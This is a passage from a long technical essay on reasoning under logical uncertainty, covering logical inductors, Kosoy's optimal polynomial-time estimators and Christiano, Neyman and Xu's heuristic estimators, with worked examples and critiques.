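where any result below 0 becomes 0 and any result above 1 becomes 1. It is odd to add a number of shares to a price, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit, but the rule serves only to identify prices that it leaves unchanged. If the firm trades in m sentences, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube, and the rule sends each point of the cube to another point of the cube. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it is.

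At such a point, the firm can only make no trade, buy at a price of 1, or sell at a price of 0 for each sentence, and none of these can make a profit in any world. Cunningham's comment slightly oversimplifies the result by describing these as prices at which the combined trader makes no bets. A firm that insists on buying one share at any price will still buy it, at a price of 1.

Without continuity, there might be no suitable prices. For example, a trader might buy one share of a sentence when the price is below 0.5 and sell one share otherwise. At a price of 0.4, it gains 0.6 if the sentence is true. At 0.5, it gains 0.5 if the sentence is false. At every price, it profits in some world. A continuous trader could instead buy 100 × (0.5 − price) shares. It switches from buying to selling almost as sharply, but it makes no trade at 0.5, so it cannot profit at that price.

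The continuity restriction matters most for sentences about the market itself. One such sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5. The discontinuous trader would win at any price, since it would buy whenever the sentence was true and sell whenever it was false. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a market with accurate beliefs about itself needs traders restricted by something like continuity.

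*Market Logic I* describes a later market that also relies on a fixed point. Its market maker can predict the day's combined orders exactly and sets prices that leave it with no risk of loss. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, and does not require the traders to be rational in any sense. The market maker's advantage in both constructions is access to the trading strategies before it sets the prices, so it does not need to be better at mathematics than the traders.

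Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist but does not identify them, and they might be irrational numbers that no finite table can hold. On day n, the program therefore searches for approximate prices, written as fractions, at which the firm's trade cannot gain more than 2^(−n) in any world. The search succeeds because the firm's largest possible gain is at most zero at the fixed point and changes continuously with the prices, so fractions close enough to the fixed point meet the limit.

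The program tries finite tables of fractional prices one by one and uses the first that passes the test. Each test is a finite calculation because the firm's orders involve only finitely many sentences. Ten sentences, for example, have at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of truth values, and the program works out the firm's gain in each. A table that passes always exists, so the search always ends, though it can take an enormous amount of time.

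The firm can gain at most 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. Its total gain therefore stays below 1 in every world, so it does not exploit the market. Since the firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did, no efficient trader does, and the prices satisfy the criterion.

### How the overpriced pair is corrected

The search for prices tests every combination of truth values, including those the deductive process has already excluded. Proofs affect the algorithm only through the caps, which depend on the worst world still possible. The example of sentences A and B shows how this influence is enough to move prices.

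Suppose first that the trader described earlier is the only one that trades in A and B. At 0.7 each, it would sell one share of each, so these prices fail the test. At 0.5 each, the prices add up to 1, so it would sell nothing and its profit would be zero in every world. Prices of 0.3 and 0.7 would also work, as would any others that add up to 1 or less. The program uses the first prices it finds that pass.

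Now add a second trader that believes both sentences are underpriced. It buys 2.5 × (0.6 − price) shares of each whenever the price is below 0.6. For simplicity, give both traders the same weight. If A and B have the same price p, the seller's orders and the buyer's orders cancel when

2p − 1 = 0.6 − p,

which gives p = 8/15, or about 0.533. The buyer takes one sixth of a share of each sentence from the seller. The firm as a whole holds nothing and gains nothing, so the program accepts these prices, although they add up to about 1.067.

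This cannot go on for long once the theorem "A and B are not both true" is on the list. The seller receives about 0.178 a day and owes at most one sixth, or 0.167. It gains at least 0.011 a day in every possible world, so no cap will stop it. The buyer pays the 0.178 and gets nothing back if the program prints something else. With a cap of 1, the buyer trades in full for five days, makes a reduced trade on the sixth, and then has to stop. The seller then trades alone again, and the prices fall until they add up to no more than 1, apart from the small error the search allows.

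Before the theorem is proved, the seller can also lose money. It loses about 0.156 a day in the world where A and B are both true, so its copies with small caps would soon have to stop. The theorem rules out that world, the only one in which the seller loses money. This doesn't improve the buyer's position, because the buyer would have gained most in that world.

Copies of the buyer with larger caps can keep trading for longer, but they have much smaller weights, so the overpricing shrinks as the buyers with the most weight run out of money. If the remaining buyers had one sixteenth of the seller's weight, the orders would cancel at a price of about 0.503 instead of 0.533.

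### What the criterion changes in the Dutch-book condition

De Finetti's condition forbids any Dutch book at a single day's prices, and only a logically omniscient reasoner can be sure of meeting it. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) offer the logical induction criterion as a weaker condition of the kind that Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells had called for.

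The criterion covers only bets that a polynomial-time program could place by writing continuous formulas. Polynomial time is not essential, since the same construction works with a list of traders that run in linear time (proportional to n), but it then protects the reasoner against fewer strategies.

The criterion also allows finite losses, whereas de Finetti's condition rules out any sure loss. A logical inductor only has to avoid losses that grow without limit. It could price A and B at 0.7 each for a million days, lose at least 400,000 to the trader in the example, and still satisfy the criterion if its later prices were those of a logical inductor. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that the prices on any particular day are reasonable.

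The criterion also makes private knowledge worth less to a trader. If a trader has secretly computed a digit of pi, its bet on that digit still counts as risky until the deductive process has listed enough theorems to settle it. A trader that makes many such bets has to limit its total exposure until they are settled.

The logical induction criterion is in one respect stricter than de Finetti's, although Yuan calls it a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A Dutch book must profit in every possible state, whereas an exploiting trader's gains only have to be unlimited in worlds that remain possible. Suppose a reasoner prices the continuum hypothesis at 0 every day. Because the hypothesis is independent of the axioms, this price can be part of a coherent set of probabilities and permits no Dutch book. But a trader can take one free share every day without risking a loss, and after n days its holdings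 are worth n in any world where the hypothesis is true. Such a world always remains possible, so the trader exploits the market, and the reasoner is not a logical inductor.

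## What do logical inductors guarantee, and how soon?

Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of their theorems about logical inductors by supposing that the prices have some fault, describing an efficient trader that would make unlimited gains from it, and concluding that the fault cannot occur. The theorems therefore apply to any prices that meet the logical induction criterion, whichever program computes them. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually excludes every world that contradicts the axioms.

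### Where the prices end up

The price of every sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that some price fell below 0.4 infinitely often and also rose above 0.6 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at the low price, wait, sell it at the high price, and start again. Each round would earn at least 0.2, and the trader would never have more than 0.4 at risk, so it would exploit the market. (The trader in the actual proof buys and sells fractions of a share near the two thresholds, because its orders have to be continuous.)

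The limits are also coherent, so provable sentences end at 1 and refutable ones at 0. If a provable sentence settled at 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then pay about 0.9 every day for a share worth 1 in every remaining world. Demski's 2012 procedure already had this kind of limiting coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues do not regard this property as the main attraction of their theory.

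If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limit lies strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. To see why the limit cannot be 0, imagine a trader that buys one share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect more and more shares, each worth 1 in a world that the axioms never exclude. Unless the axioms refute a sentence, its limit is also at least C × 2^(−k), where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive number, so simpler sentences have a higher guaranteed minimum.

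Non-dogmatism makes it possible to add axioms later. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus B. The definition caps the ratio at 1 because early prices can make it larger. For example, if "A and B" has a price of 0.12 and B has a price of 0.01, the ratio is 12.

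The probability that a logical inductor assigns to a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's, tends to 1 if the axioms prove the conjecture, to 0 if they refute it, and to something in between if they do neither. The theory guarantees little else about a single conjecture, and no theorem gives a date by which the probability will be close to its limit or a value for the probability today.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

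The more distinctive theorems are about sequences of sentences. A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth sentence in time polynomial in n, even if checking whether the sentence is true takes far longer. For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Each sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can still be proved by running the program on that input. If the program is slow, the proofs quickly become enormous.

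A logical inductor learns to price provable sentences correctly without waiting for their proofs. Provability induction is the theorem that, for any efficiently computable sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

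To prove the theorem, suppose that on infinitely many days n, the price of the nth sentence is 0.9 or less. On day n, the trader can buy only the nth sentence. It holds at most one share in total of sentences it has not yet seen proved, so if it already holds 0.3 of a share, it can buy up to 0.7. It buys the full amount allowed at a price of 0.9 or less and nothing at 0.95 or more. Between these prices it buys part of that amount, for example half at 0.925, so its orders change continuously with prices. To find out which earlier sentences have been proved, it runs the deductive process for a limited number of steps each day. This limit keeps the trader's running time polynomial and may delay its finding a proof, but it still finds every proof eventually.

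The trader never risks more than 0.95, because it holds at most one share in sentences without a known proof and paid less than 0.95 a share. Every other share it has bought is worth 1 in all the remaining worlds, a gain of at least 0.05.

It remains to show that the trader's purchases grow without limit. If they added up to a finite number of shares, then from some day on, all further purchases together would come to less than half a share. But once the proofs of its earlier sentences had arrived, the trader would always have room for more than half a share, and it would fill that room the next time the price was 0.9 or less. This is a contradiction, so the purchases grow without limit. The trader's gains do too, so it exploits the market. Since no efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price is 0.9 or less only finitely often. The same argument works for every threshold below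 1, so the price tends to 1.

The difference between a sequence and a single sentence is especially clear for the consistency of arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor over Peano's axioms learns by day n to give a probability near 1 to "no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from these axioms". But its probability for the general sentence "Peano's axioms are consistent" converges to a limit below 1, because Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that sentence.

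### What "in a timely manner" means

Garrabrant and colleagues describe results of this kind as learning "in a timely manner". Let φₙ be the nth sentence, Pₙ(φₙ) its price on day n, and pₙ the probability it should have. The prices are timely if for every margin ε > 0 there is a day N such that

|Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for every n > N.

Suppose the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 10^(n−1). If N is 25, the 30th sentence has about the right price on day 30, although its proof does not arrive until day 10^29. This gap grows with each later sentence.

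The choice of day n for the nth sentence is mostly a convention. The even-numbered sentences also form an efficiently computable sequence, so the inductor learns to price sentence 2n by day n. The same argument applies to sentence n². Another theorem ensures that if the sentences are provable, then for large n the price of the nth sentence stays near 1 from day n onwards.

But the definition allows N to be any finite number, so "timely" can still mean very late. It also gives no way to tell whether day N has passed. Until then, the prices may be wrong by any amount.

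### Digits of pi and honest averages

A variation on the same trader works for sequences that look random. Suppose a tenth of the sentences in a sequence are true, and the sequence is pseudorandom even for selection rules that use the market's prices. If the price repeatedly fell to 0.06, the trader could buy at about that price. Its purchases would follow an efficient selection rule, so a tenth of its shares would pay out and it would gain about 0.04 a share on average. If the price repeatedly rose to 0.14, a similar trader could sell. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore tends to 0.1.

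The usual example, "the nth digit of pi is a 7", works only if the digits are far enough out. Known methods can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, so a trader could know it by day n, and the price would tend to the true answer instead of 0.1. In their detailed example, Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ack(n, n). The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) has more digits than anyone could write down. A program can write the sentence quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find the digit. If the truth of these sentences is pseudorandom with frequency 1/10, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. Each sentence's price later moves to 0 or 1 when the answer becomes available, which may take an extremely long time.

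For other sequences, one possible guarantee is that the prices are calibrated, which means that about 80 percent of the sentences priced near 0.8 turn out to be true. This is harder to guarantee than it seems, because even reasonable prices can look badly calibrated almost all the time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each block are either all true or all false, depending on a single distant digit of pi. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price every sentence at about 0.5. If the fourth block is true, at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90 percent. If the fifth block is then false, at least 10,000 of the first 11,111 are false, and the proportion of true sentences drops to 10 percent or less.

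The calibration theorem allows for such cases. It applies to a sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and specifically to those whose price on the day in question is between, say, 0.75 and 0.85. If the proportion of true sentences among them converges, its limit is in that range. Otherwise, the proportion still comes arbitrarily close to the range infinitely often. A stronger result holds if a polynomial-time program can find out whether each selected sentence is true before the market has to price the next one. In that case, the gap between the average price and the proportion of true sentences shrinks to zero.

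Calibration alone is a weak standard because a reasoner can manipulate it. If fewer than 80 percent of the sentences it assigned probability 0.8 have turned out true, it can raise the proportion by assigning 0.8 to sentences it knows are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a more general result about selections of sentences that an efficient rule can make. If the gap between the average assigned probability and the proportion of true sentences in such a selection converges, it converges to zero.

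The prices also come to reflect relations between sequences. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three, the seven prices in later groups add up to about 3, even while individual prices change as evidence arrives. The same holds for any linear relation that a program can generate efficiently.

### Beliefs about its own prices

The axioms can describe any program, including the one that computes the prices, so some sentences are about the market itself. A logical inductor learns to price these accurately too. For example, if the nth sentence in a sequence is "the price of φₙ on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", its price on day n tends to 1 on the days when it is true and to 0 on the days when it is false, except when the price of φₙ is very close to 0.6 or 0.7.

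Because trades must vary continuously with prices, the market can also handle paradoxical sentences that refer to their own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the nth sentence in a sequence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 0.8, that price converges to 0.8 as n grows. The price gets so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can reliably profit from guessing which side it is on.

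Self-trust concerns later prices. In the long run, today's price of a sentence equals the price that the inductor expects it to have on a chosen later day. If it could predict that the price would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, it would already have raised it. A stronger theorem is roughly that

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

Even if a logical inductor assigns φ a low probability today, it assigns φ a probability of at least about 95 percent on the assumption that it will later assign φ more than 95 percent.

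This cannot always hold. Suppose that φ is true exactly when its later price is below 0.5. If the later price is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor should not rely on that price. The theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one, which gives little weight to later prices only just above p. The inductor can then rely on its later prices in general and still identify the cases where a paradox would make them misleading.

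### How long the learning takes

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm. The running time depends on the orders in which the program lists traders and tries fractional prices, which they don't specify. For logical inductors in general, they expect a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. They present measuring this trade-off as an open problem.

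One limit on speed has been proved for every logical inductor over axioms that can describe computer programs. No program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. If such a program existed, two searches run at once could test whether any given sentence is provable. The first looks for a proof. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the one the program gave for that margin, on which the price is still more than that margin below 1. If the sentence is provable, only the first search succeeds. If it is not provable, its price has a limit below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. But it is a classical result that no program can test provability for every sentence.

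The same limit applies to N in the definition of timely learning, because a single sentence repeated every day is also an efficiently computable sequence. It also applies to a plain proof search that assigns a sentence probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 afterwards, so it is not specific to logical inductors. The limit rules out a rate that covers all provable sentences, but useful rates may still exist for narrower classes.

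The trader from the proof of provability induction illustrates how slow the learning could be. Suppose again that the proof of the nth sentence arrives on day 10^(n−1), and that the market prices each new sentence at 0.9. At best, the trader buys the first sentence on day 1, the second on day 2, and then nothing until the second sentence's proof arrives on day 10. It then buys the tenth sentence and waits until day one billion for its proof, and its next purchase after that pays off on a day whose number has a billion digits.

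This trader has the most influence if it comes first in the list used by the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues. Its copies then have a combined weight of 1/2 in the trading firm, and all the other traders can lose at most 1 between them. The firm's total gain stays below 1, so this trader's gain must stay below 4. It gains 0.1 on each purchase, so it can make at most 39 purchases before the prices have to change. Other traders might correct the prices much sooner. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed the traders in their proof sketches for simplicity and that cleverer ones would profit faster, but their theorems do not establish how much faster.

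### Claims and complaints

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that various writers had wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty. They designed their criterion to meet two of these, computability and safety from efficient Dutch books, and derived ten more from it. They regard this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning about mathematics, just as the many consequences of avoiding Dutch books support probability theory. They accept that readers may disagree about how well the theory achieves a property that holds only in the long run.

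Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and compared it with Ray Solomonoff's method of predicting observations, which no computer can carry out but which has been useful in theory. Their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, makes no decisions, and cannot focus on a chosen question such as Goldbach's conjecture. It also helps little with the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980 and Garber tried to solve, because it finds new theories only by trying every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. In their shorter 2017 paper, they add that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

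Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents based on learning theory, made four complaints about logical induction in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The first is that its guarantees are only about beliefs. Kosoy wants guarantees about how well an agent achieves its goals in the outside world. Garrabrant and his co-authors had already conceded this limitation, so the disagreement is over how much it matters. The theory covers what a limited reasoner should believe about a distant digit of pi, but not whether an agent will succeed.

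The second complaint is more damaging, because it applies even to someone who cares only about beliefs. The guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates, and the inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems that it does not choose. Kosoy considers this "bound to be astronomically inefficient". If a reasoner wants to know whether a certain program outputs 0, it would help to run that program or a similar one, but a deductive process that lists theorems by length of proof may spend a very long time on irrelevant ones first. Better bounds for the existing algorithm would not remove this problem, because the reasoner would still need a way to decide which calculations to carry out.

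Kosoy also objects that the theory is not concerned with computational complexity. The criterion's polynomial-time limit applies only to the traders. The program that sets the prices has no such limit, and it finds each day's prices by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest an experiment that might help. It would use only very fast traders in a narrow domain and look for approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent, which improves a solution by repeated small adjustments. They leave open whether this would learn logical patterns well in practice.

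The last of the four complaints is that a logical inductor does not use what it has learned to improve its own learning. Its prices improve because unsuccessful traders run out of money and successful ones keep trading. But the rules for listing traders, setting their starting weights and searching for prices never change. Even if the inductor assigned a probability near 1 to the claim that some shortcut would find the prices faster, the algorithm would not use that shortcut. Kosoy still thinks logical induction might have a useful role in a better theory of agents.

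The theory also does little to help predict where a limited reasoner will fail. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) includes predictive models of bounded rationality among 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Predicting failures requires upper bounds on what a reasoner can work out, and the theorems about logical inductors are nearly all lower bounds. For example, one could run the same construction with exponential-time traders, which can spot many more patterns. No polynomial-time trader could exploit the resulting prices either, so this far more capable reasoner is also a logical inductor. Knowing that a system meets the criterion therefore does not show that there is any particular calculation the system cannot do.

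## Is there a best estimate of an answer within a fixed computing budget?

The logical induction criterion limits the computing time of the traders, but not of the program that sets the prices. One could instead limit the estimating program itself and compare it with every other program under the same limit. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) builds a theory on this comparison and introduces it with a bet.

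A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. About 6 in 100 numbers of this size are prime. A little mental arithmetic shows that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the probability by factors of 2, 3/2 and 5/4:

0.06 × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 ≈ 0.22.

A stake of 1 on "prime" then has an expected gain of about 0.22 × 10 − 0.78 = 1.42, so the bet looks good. It loses, because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099. This loss does not make 0.22 a bad estimate for someone with a few seconds to think. To judge the method behind the estimate, we have to test it on many numbers.

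### The lowest average error within reach

A problem in Kosoy's theory consists of a function f, which gives the correct answer to every question, and a probability distribution over questions for each size k. For yes-or-no questions, f is 1 or 0. An estimator P is a program that takes k and a question x and returns a number, in time polynomial in k. Its error is the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over questions from the distribution. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

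average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε is negligible. This means that ε eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such power. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible and 1/k^10 is not.

The definition is modeled on the fact that the expected value, given some information, is the guess with the lowest average squared error. Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is even. Among all rules that use just this information, "guess 4 if even and 3 if odd" has the lowest average squared error, because 4 is the average of 2, 4 and 6, and 3 is the average of 1, 3 and 5. Kosoy's definition restricts the rules by computing time instead of by information.

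The term ε(k) is needed because a rival can always contain a table of correct answers to every question up to some size, such as 20. No estimator could match all such tables at every size without being exact. The term allows for tables that cover any finite number of sizes, and for rivals that have exact answers to a few special questions of each size. For example, if there are 2^k equally likely questions of size k and Q has exact answers to k³ of them, then at k = 100 Q has exact answers to fewer than one question in 10^24.

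A polynomial-time test for primality has been known since 2002, so the optimal estimator for primality under this definition gives the right answers. The estimate of 0.22 applies to a much smaller computing budget.

### A fixed bit with a best estimate of 1/2

A better example comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time program can recover an input from the output except with negligible probability. Let g be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and let x and y be random strings of k bits. The question consists of g(x) and y. The answer is 1 if x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. If x is 1011 and y is 1101, both have a 1 in the first and last positions, so the answer is 0.

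Only one x produces g(x), so the question determines the answer. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no polynomial-time program can guess this bit with more than a negligible advantage over a coin flip. Cryptographers call such a bit a hard-core predicate.

A program that always answers 1/2 is off by 1/2 every time, so its error (the average squared distance from the correct answer) is 1/4. Kosoy proves that this program is optimal. Suppose that some feasible program Q had an error of 0.24 at infinitely many sizes. A guesser could then guess 1 with probability equal to Q's estimate, and 0 otherwise. Its chance of being wrong would be the average distance between Q's estimate and the correct answer, which is at most the square root of Q's error, or √0.24 ≈ 0.49. The guesser would be right at least 51 percent of the time at those sizes, which contradicts the theorem of Goldreich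 and Levin. The same argument rules out any other non-negligible improvement.

The number 1/2 is therefore a probability for a bit that is already fixed, and there is a proof that no feasible program does noticeably better. The example meets the goals of both families of theories, but the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. Kosoy expects explicit examples to be hard to find in general, because proving that an estimator is optimal requires showing that no feasible alternative does noticeably better.

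### When an optimal estimator exists

Suppose that the only question of size k is whether the binary digit of pi at position 2^k is a 1. Always estimating 1/2 is not optimal, because at every size either the program "always 0" or the program "always 1" is exactly right, and its squared error is lower by 1/4. An optimal estimator can do at most negligibly worse than either program at every size, so it would have to compute the digits almost perfectly. If no polynomial-time program can do that, this problem has no optimal estimator. Kosoy proves a general result of this kind for problems in which the size alone determines the answer.

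A different distribution avoids the difficulty. Let the question of size k be about the digit at a random position between 2^k and 2^(k+1), and suppose that about half of the digits in that range are ones. "Always 0" and "always 1" then both have an error of about 1/2, while the estimate 1/2 still has an error of 1/4. Nobody knows whether some feasible program does better.

Kosoy can guarantee an optimal estimator for every problem by changing two parts of the definition. One change is to allow advice, a string of extra bits that the program receives for each size and time budget. The advice can then be the best program of a certain length, which the estimator runs. Twenty bits are enough to pick one program out of about a million. Kosoy suggests thinking of advice as slow preparation for a fast program, although for some problems no program could compute the advice.

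The other change is to use a weaker error term, which has to be small only on average. This helps because, for most time budgets, a polynomially larger budget reduces the error only slightly. Suppose the budget is squared repeatedly, from 10 steps to 100, then 10,000, and so on. For yes-or-no questions, the lowest possible error starts at 1 or less and never rises, so no more than ten of these squarings can reduce it by 0.1 or more.

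The more practical existence theorem covers problems for which a program can quickly generate random questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. The hard-core bit is one such problem, because a program can easily choose x and y and then compute both g(x) and the bit, even though nobody can feasibly compute the bit from the question. Kosoy's estimator generates a sample of solved questions, runs every short program on the sample, and uses the one with the lowest total squared error to answer the real question. With a length limit of 10 bits, it would test about 2,000 programs on 10,000 sampled questions. This is a standard machine learning method, with programs as the hypotheses, and it needs no advice if the generating program needs none. Its guarantee also uses the weaker error term.

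### What carries over from probability theory

Optimal estimators have many of the properties of expected values, mostly because their errors are unpredictable. Let S be any quantity between −1 and 1 that a feasible program can compute from the question, and let c be the average of (P − f) × S. Subtracting c × S from P lowers its error by at least c². An optimal P can be improved by at most ε, so c² ≤ ε. If ε is 0.0001, for example, c is at most 0.01. The improved program needs an approximate value of c at each size, which is one reason many of Kosoy's theorems allow a little advice.

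Optimal estimators are therefore calibrated. Kosoy proves that the estimates in any chosen range are calibrated to within √(ε/α), where α is the share of questions with estimates in that range. If ε is 0.0001, this margin is 0.02 when the range contains a quarter of the questions and 0.1 when it contains a hundredth.

If two properties can't both hold, adding their optimal estimators gives an optimal estimator for "one or the other", provided that the estimators' errors are unpredictable in the sense above. Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives a conditional estimate, which is optimal for L among the questions with property M as long as M is not too rare. If it is hard enough to tell when a question lacks M, these conditional estimates are well defined even for questions without M. One can then ask what would probably hold if a false mathematical statement were true,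 whereas in classical logic a false statement implies everything.

Two optimal estimators for the same problem differ at most slightly on average. If both had an error of 0.2 and their estimates were 0.2 apart on every question, the midpoint of those estimates would have an error of 0.2 − 0.2²/4 = 0.19, so neither estimator would be optimal. They may still disagree completely about rare questions, so the theory does not determine the estimate for any single question.

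The best estimate also depends on the distribution of questions. Suppose someone selects the strings x and y so that the hard-core bit is 1 three-quarters of the time. No feasible program can identify which questions have the answer 1, but the best estimate for all of them is now 3/4, with an error of 0.1875 instead of 0.25. But an optimal estimator remains optimal if a feasible rule gives some questions more weight than others, unless nearly all the weight falls on very rare questions. Kosoy's theory takes the distribution as given, so someone who sees a single number plate still has to decide whether to treat it as a typical seven-digit number or as one that a puzzle-setter made by multiplying two primes.

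### Estimates from arguments

A mathematician estimates the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, from an argument about primes, not by looking for the program that does best over a distribution of similar questions. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose to make such reasoning precise. Their "heuristic estimator" is an efficient program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. It resembles a proof checker, except that it always gives an estimate and may change it when given another argument.

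Their main principle, the presumption of independence, is to multiply the probabilities of two events when nothing is known about how the events are related. A random number up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and infinitely many in total. The estimate needs correcting because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent.

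The same reasoning predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1 if it ignores the fact that one number in each pair is even. The probabilities from such an argument account for unlucky outcomes, but not for the chance that the argument has missed a connection.

Fermat's last theorem, that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2, shows how the presumption of independence can work well and how it can fail. For n = 4, the presumption gives a 2.8 percent chance of a solution. Checking the case a = 6 lowers this to 2.3 percent, and accounting for common factors lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two more corrections raise it to 2.2 percent. For n = 3, the method gives a probability of 1 and predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, but there are none. It fails because a formula turns any solution into larger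 ones, and every large solution arises in this way from smaller ones, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

### A circuit with a hidden connection

Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest logical circuits as a simple setting for studying such estimates. The following circuit reproduces the figures in their example. Its inputs a, b and c are independent random bits. Gate S outputs 1 if a and c differ. Gate G outputs 1 if S is 1 and at least one of a and b is 1. Gate H outputs 1 if S is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. The circuit outputs 1 if exactly one of G and H is 1.

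The simplest estimator treats the inputs to every gate as independent. S is 1 with probability 1/2, and "a or b" is 1 with probability 3/4, so G gets 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and so does H. The estimate for the output is

3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 ≈ 0.47.

A further argument might be that G and H both depend on S. If S is 0, both gates are 0 and so is the output. If S is 1, each gate is 1 with probability 3/4, and treating them as otherwise independent gives a probability of 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 that the output is 1. The revised estimate is 1/2 × 3/8, or about 0.19.

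A further argument might use the fact that when S is 1, exactly one of a and c is 1. In that case, G and H are both 1 if b is 1, but only one of them is 1 if b is 0. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when S is 1 and b is 0, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. This is the correct value, and no further argument should change it.

A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead even a good estimator.

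### Conditions that are hard to meet together

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six conditions that a good heuristic estimator should meet. The fourth and sixth are informal because nobody has defined exactly when an argument connects two quantities or when it is irrelevant.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a plain number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
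| Respect for proofs | Given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0, whatever other arguments there are. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged. |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments has no effect. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

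These conditions exclude some natural methods, such as taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that the proofs allow. If A and B are bits about which nobody can prove anything, the midpoint is 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

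In 2022, Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best attempt for circuits takes advice about which correlations to track, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) showed that, unless P = PP, no polynomial-time estimator can always keep its probabilities between 0 and 1 while being linear and respecting proofs. Few computer scientists believe that P = PP, which would mean that a polynomial-time program could decide whether any given circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs.

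Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no further information, each digit counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 changes it back to 90. When all the digits are known, the sum is 78. Before any of these proofs arrives, the best estimate of the next estimate should be 90, since any predictable change should already have happened. In symbols, if G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y from a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a part of Π, then

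G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

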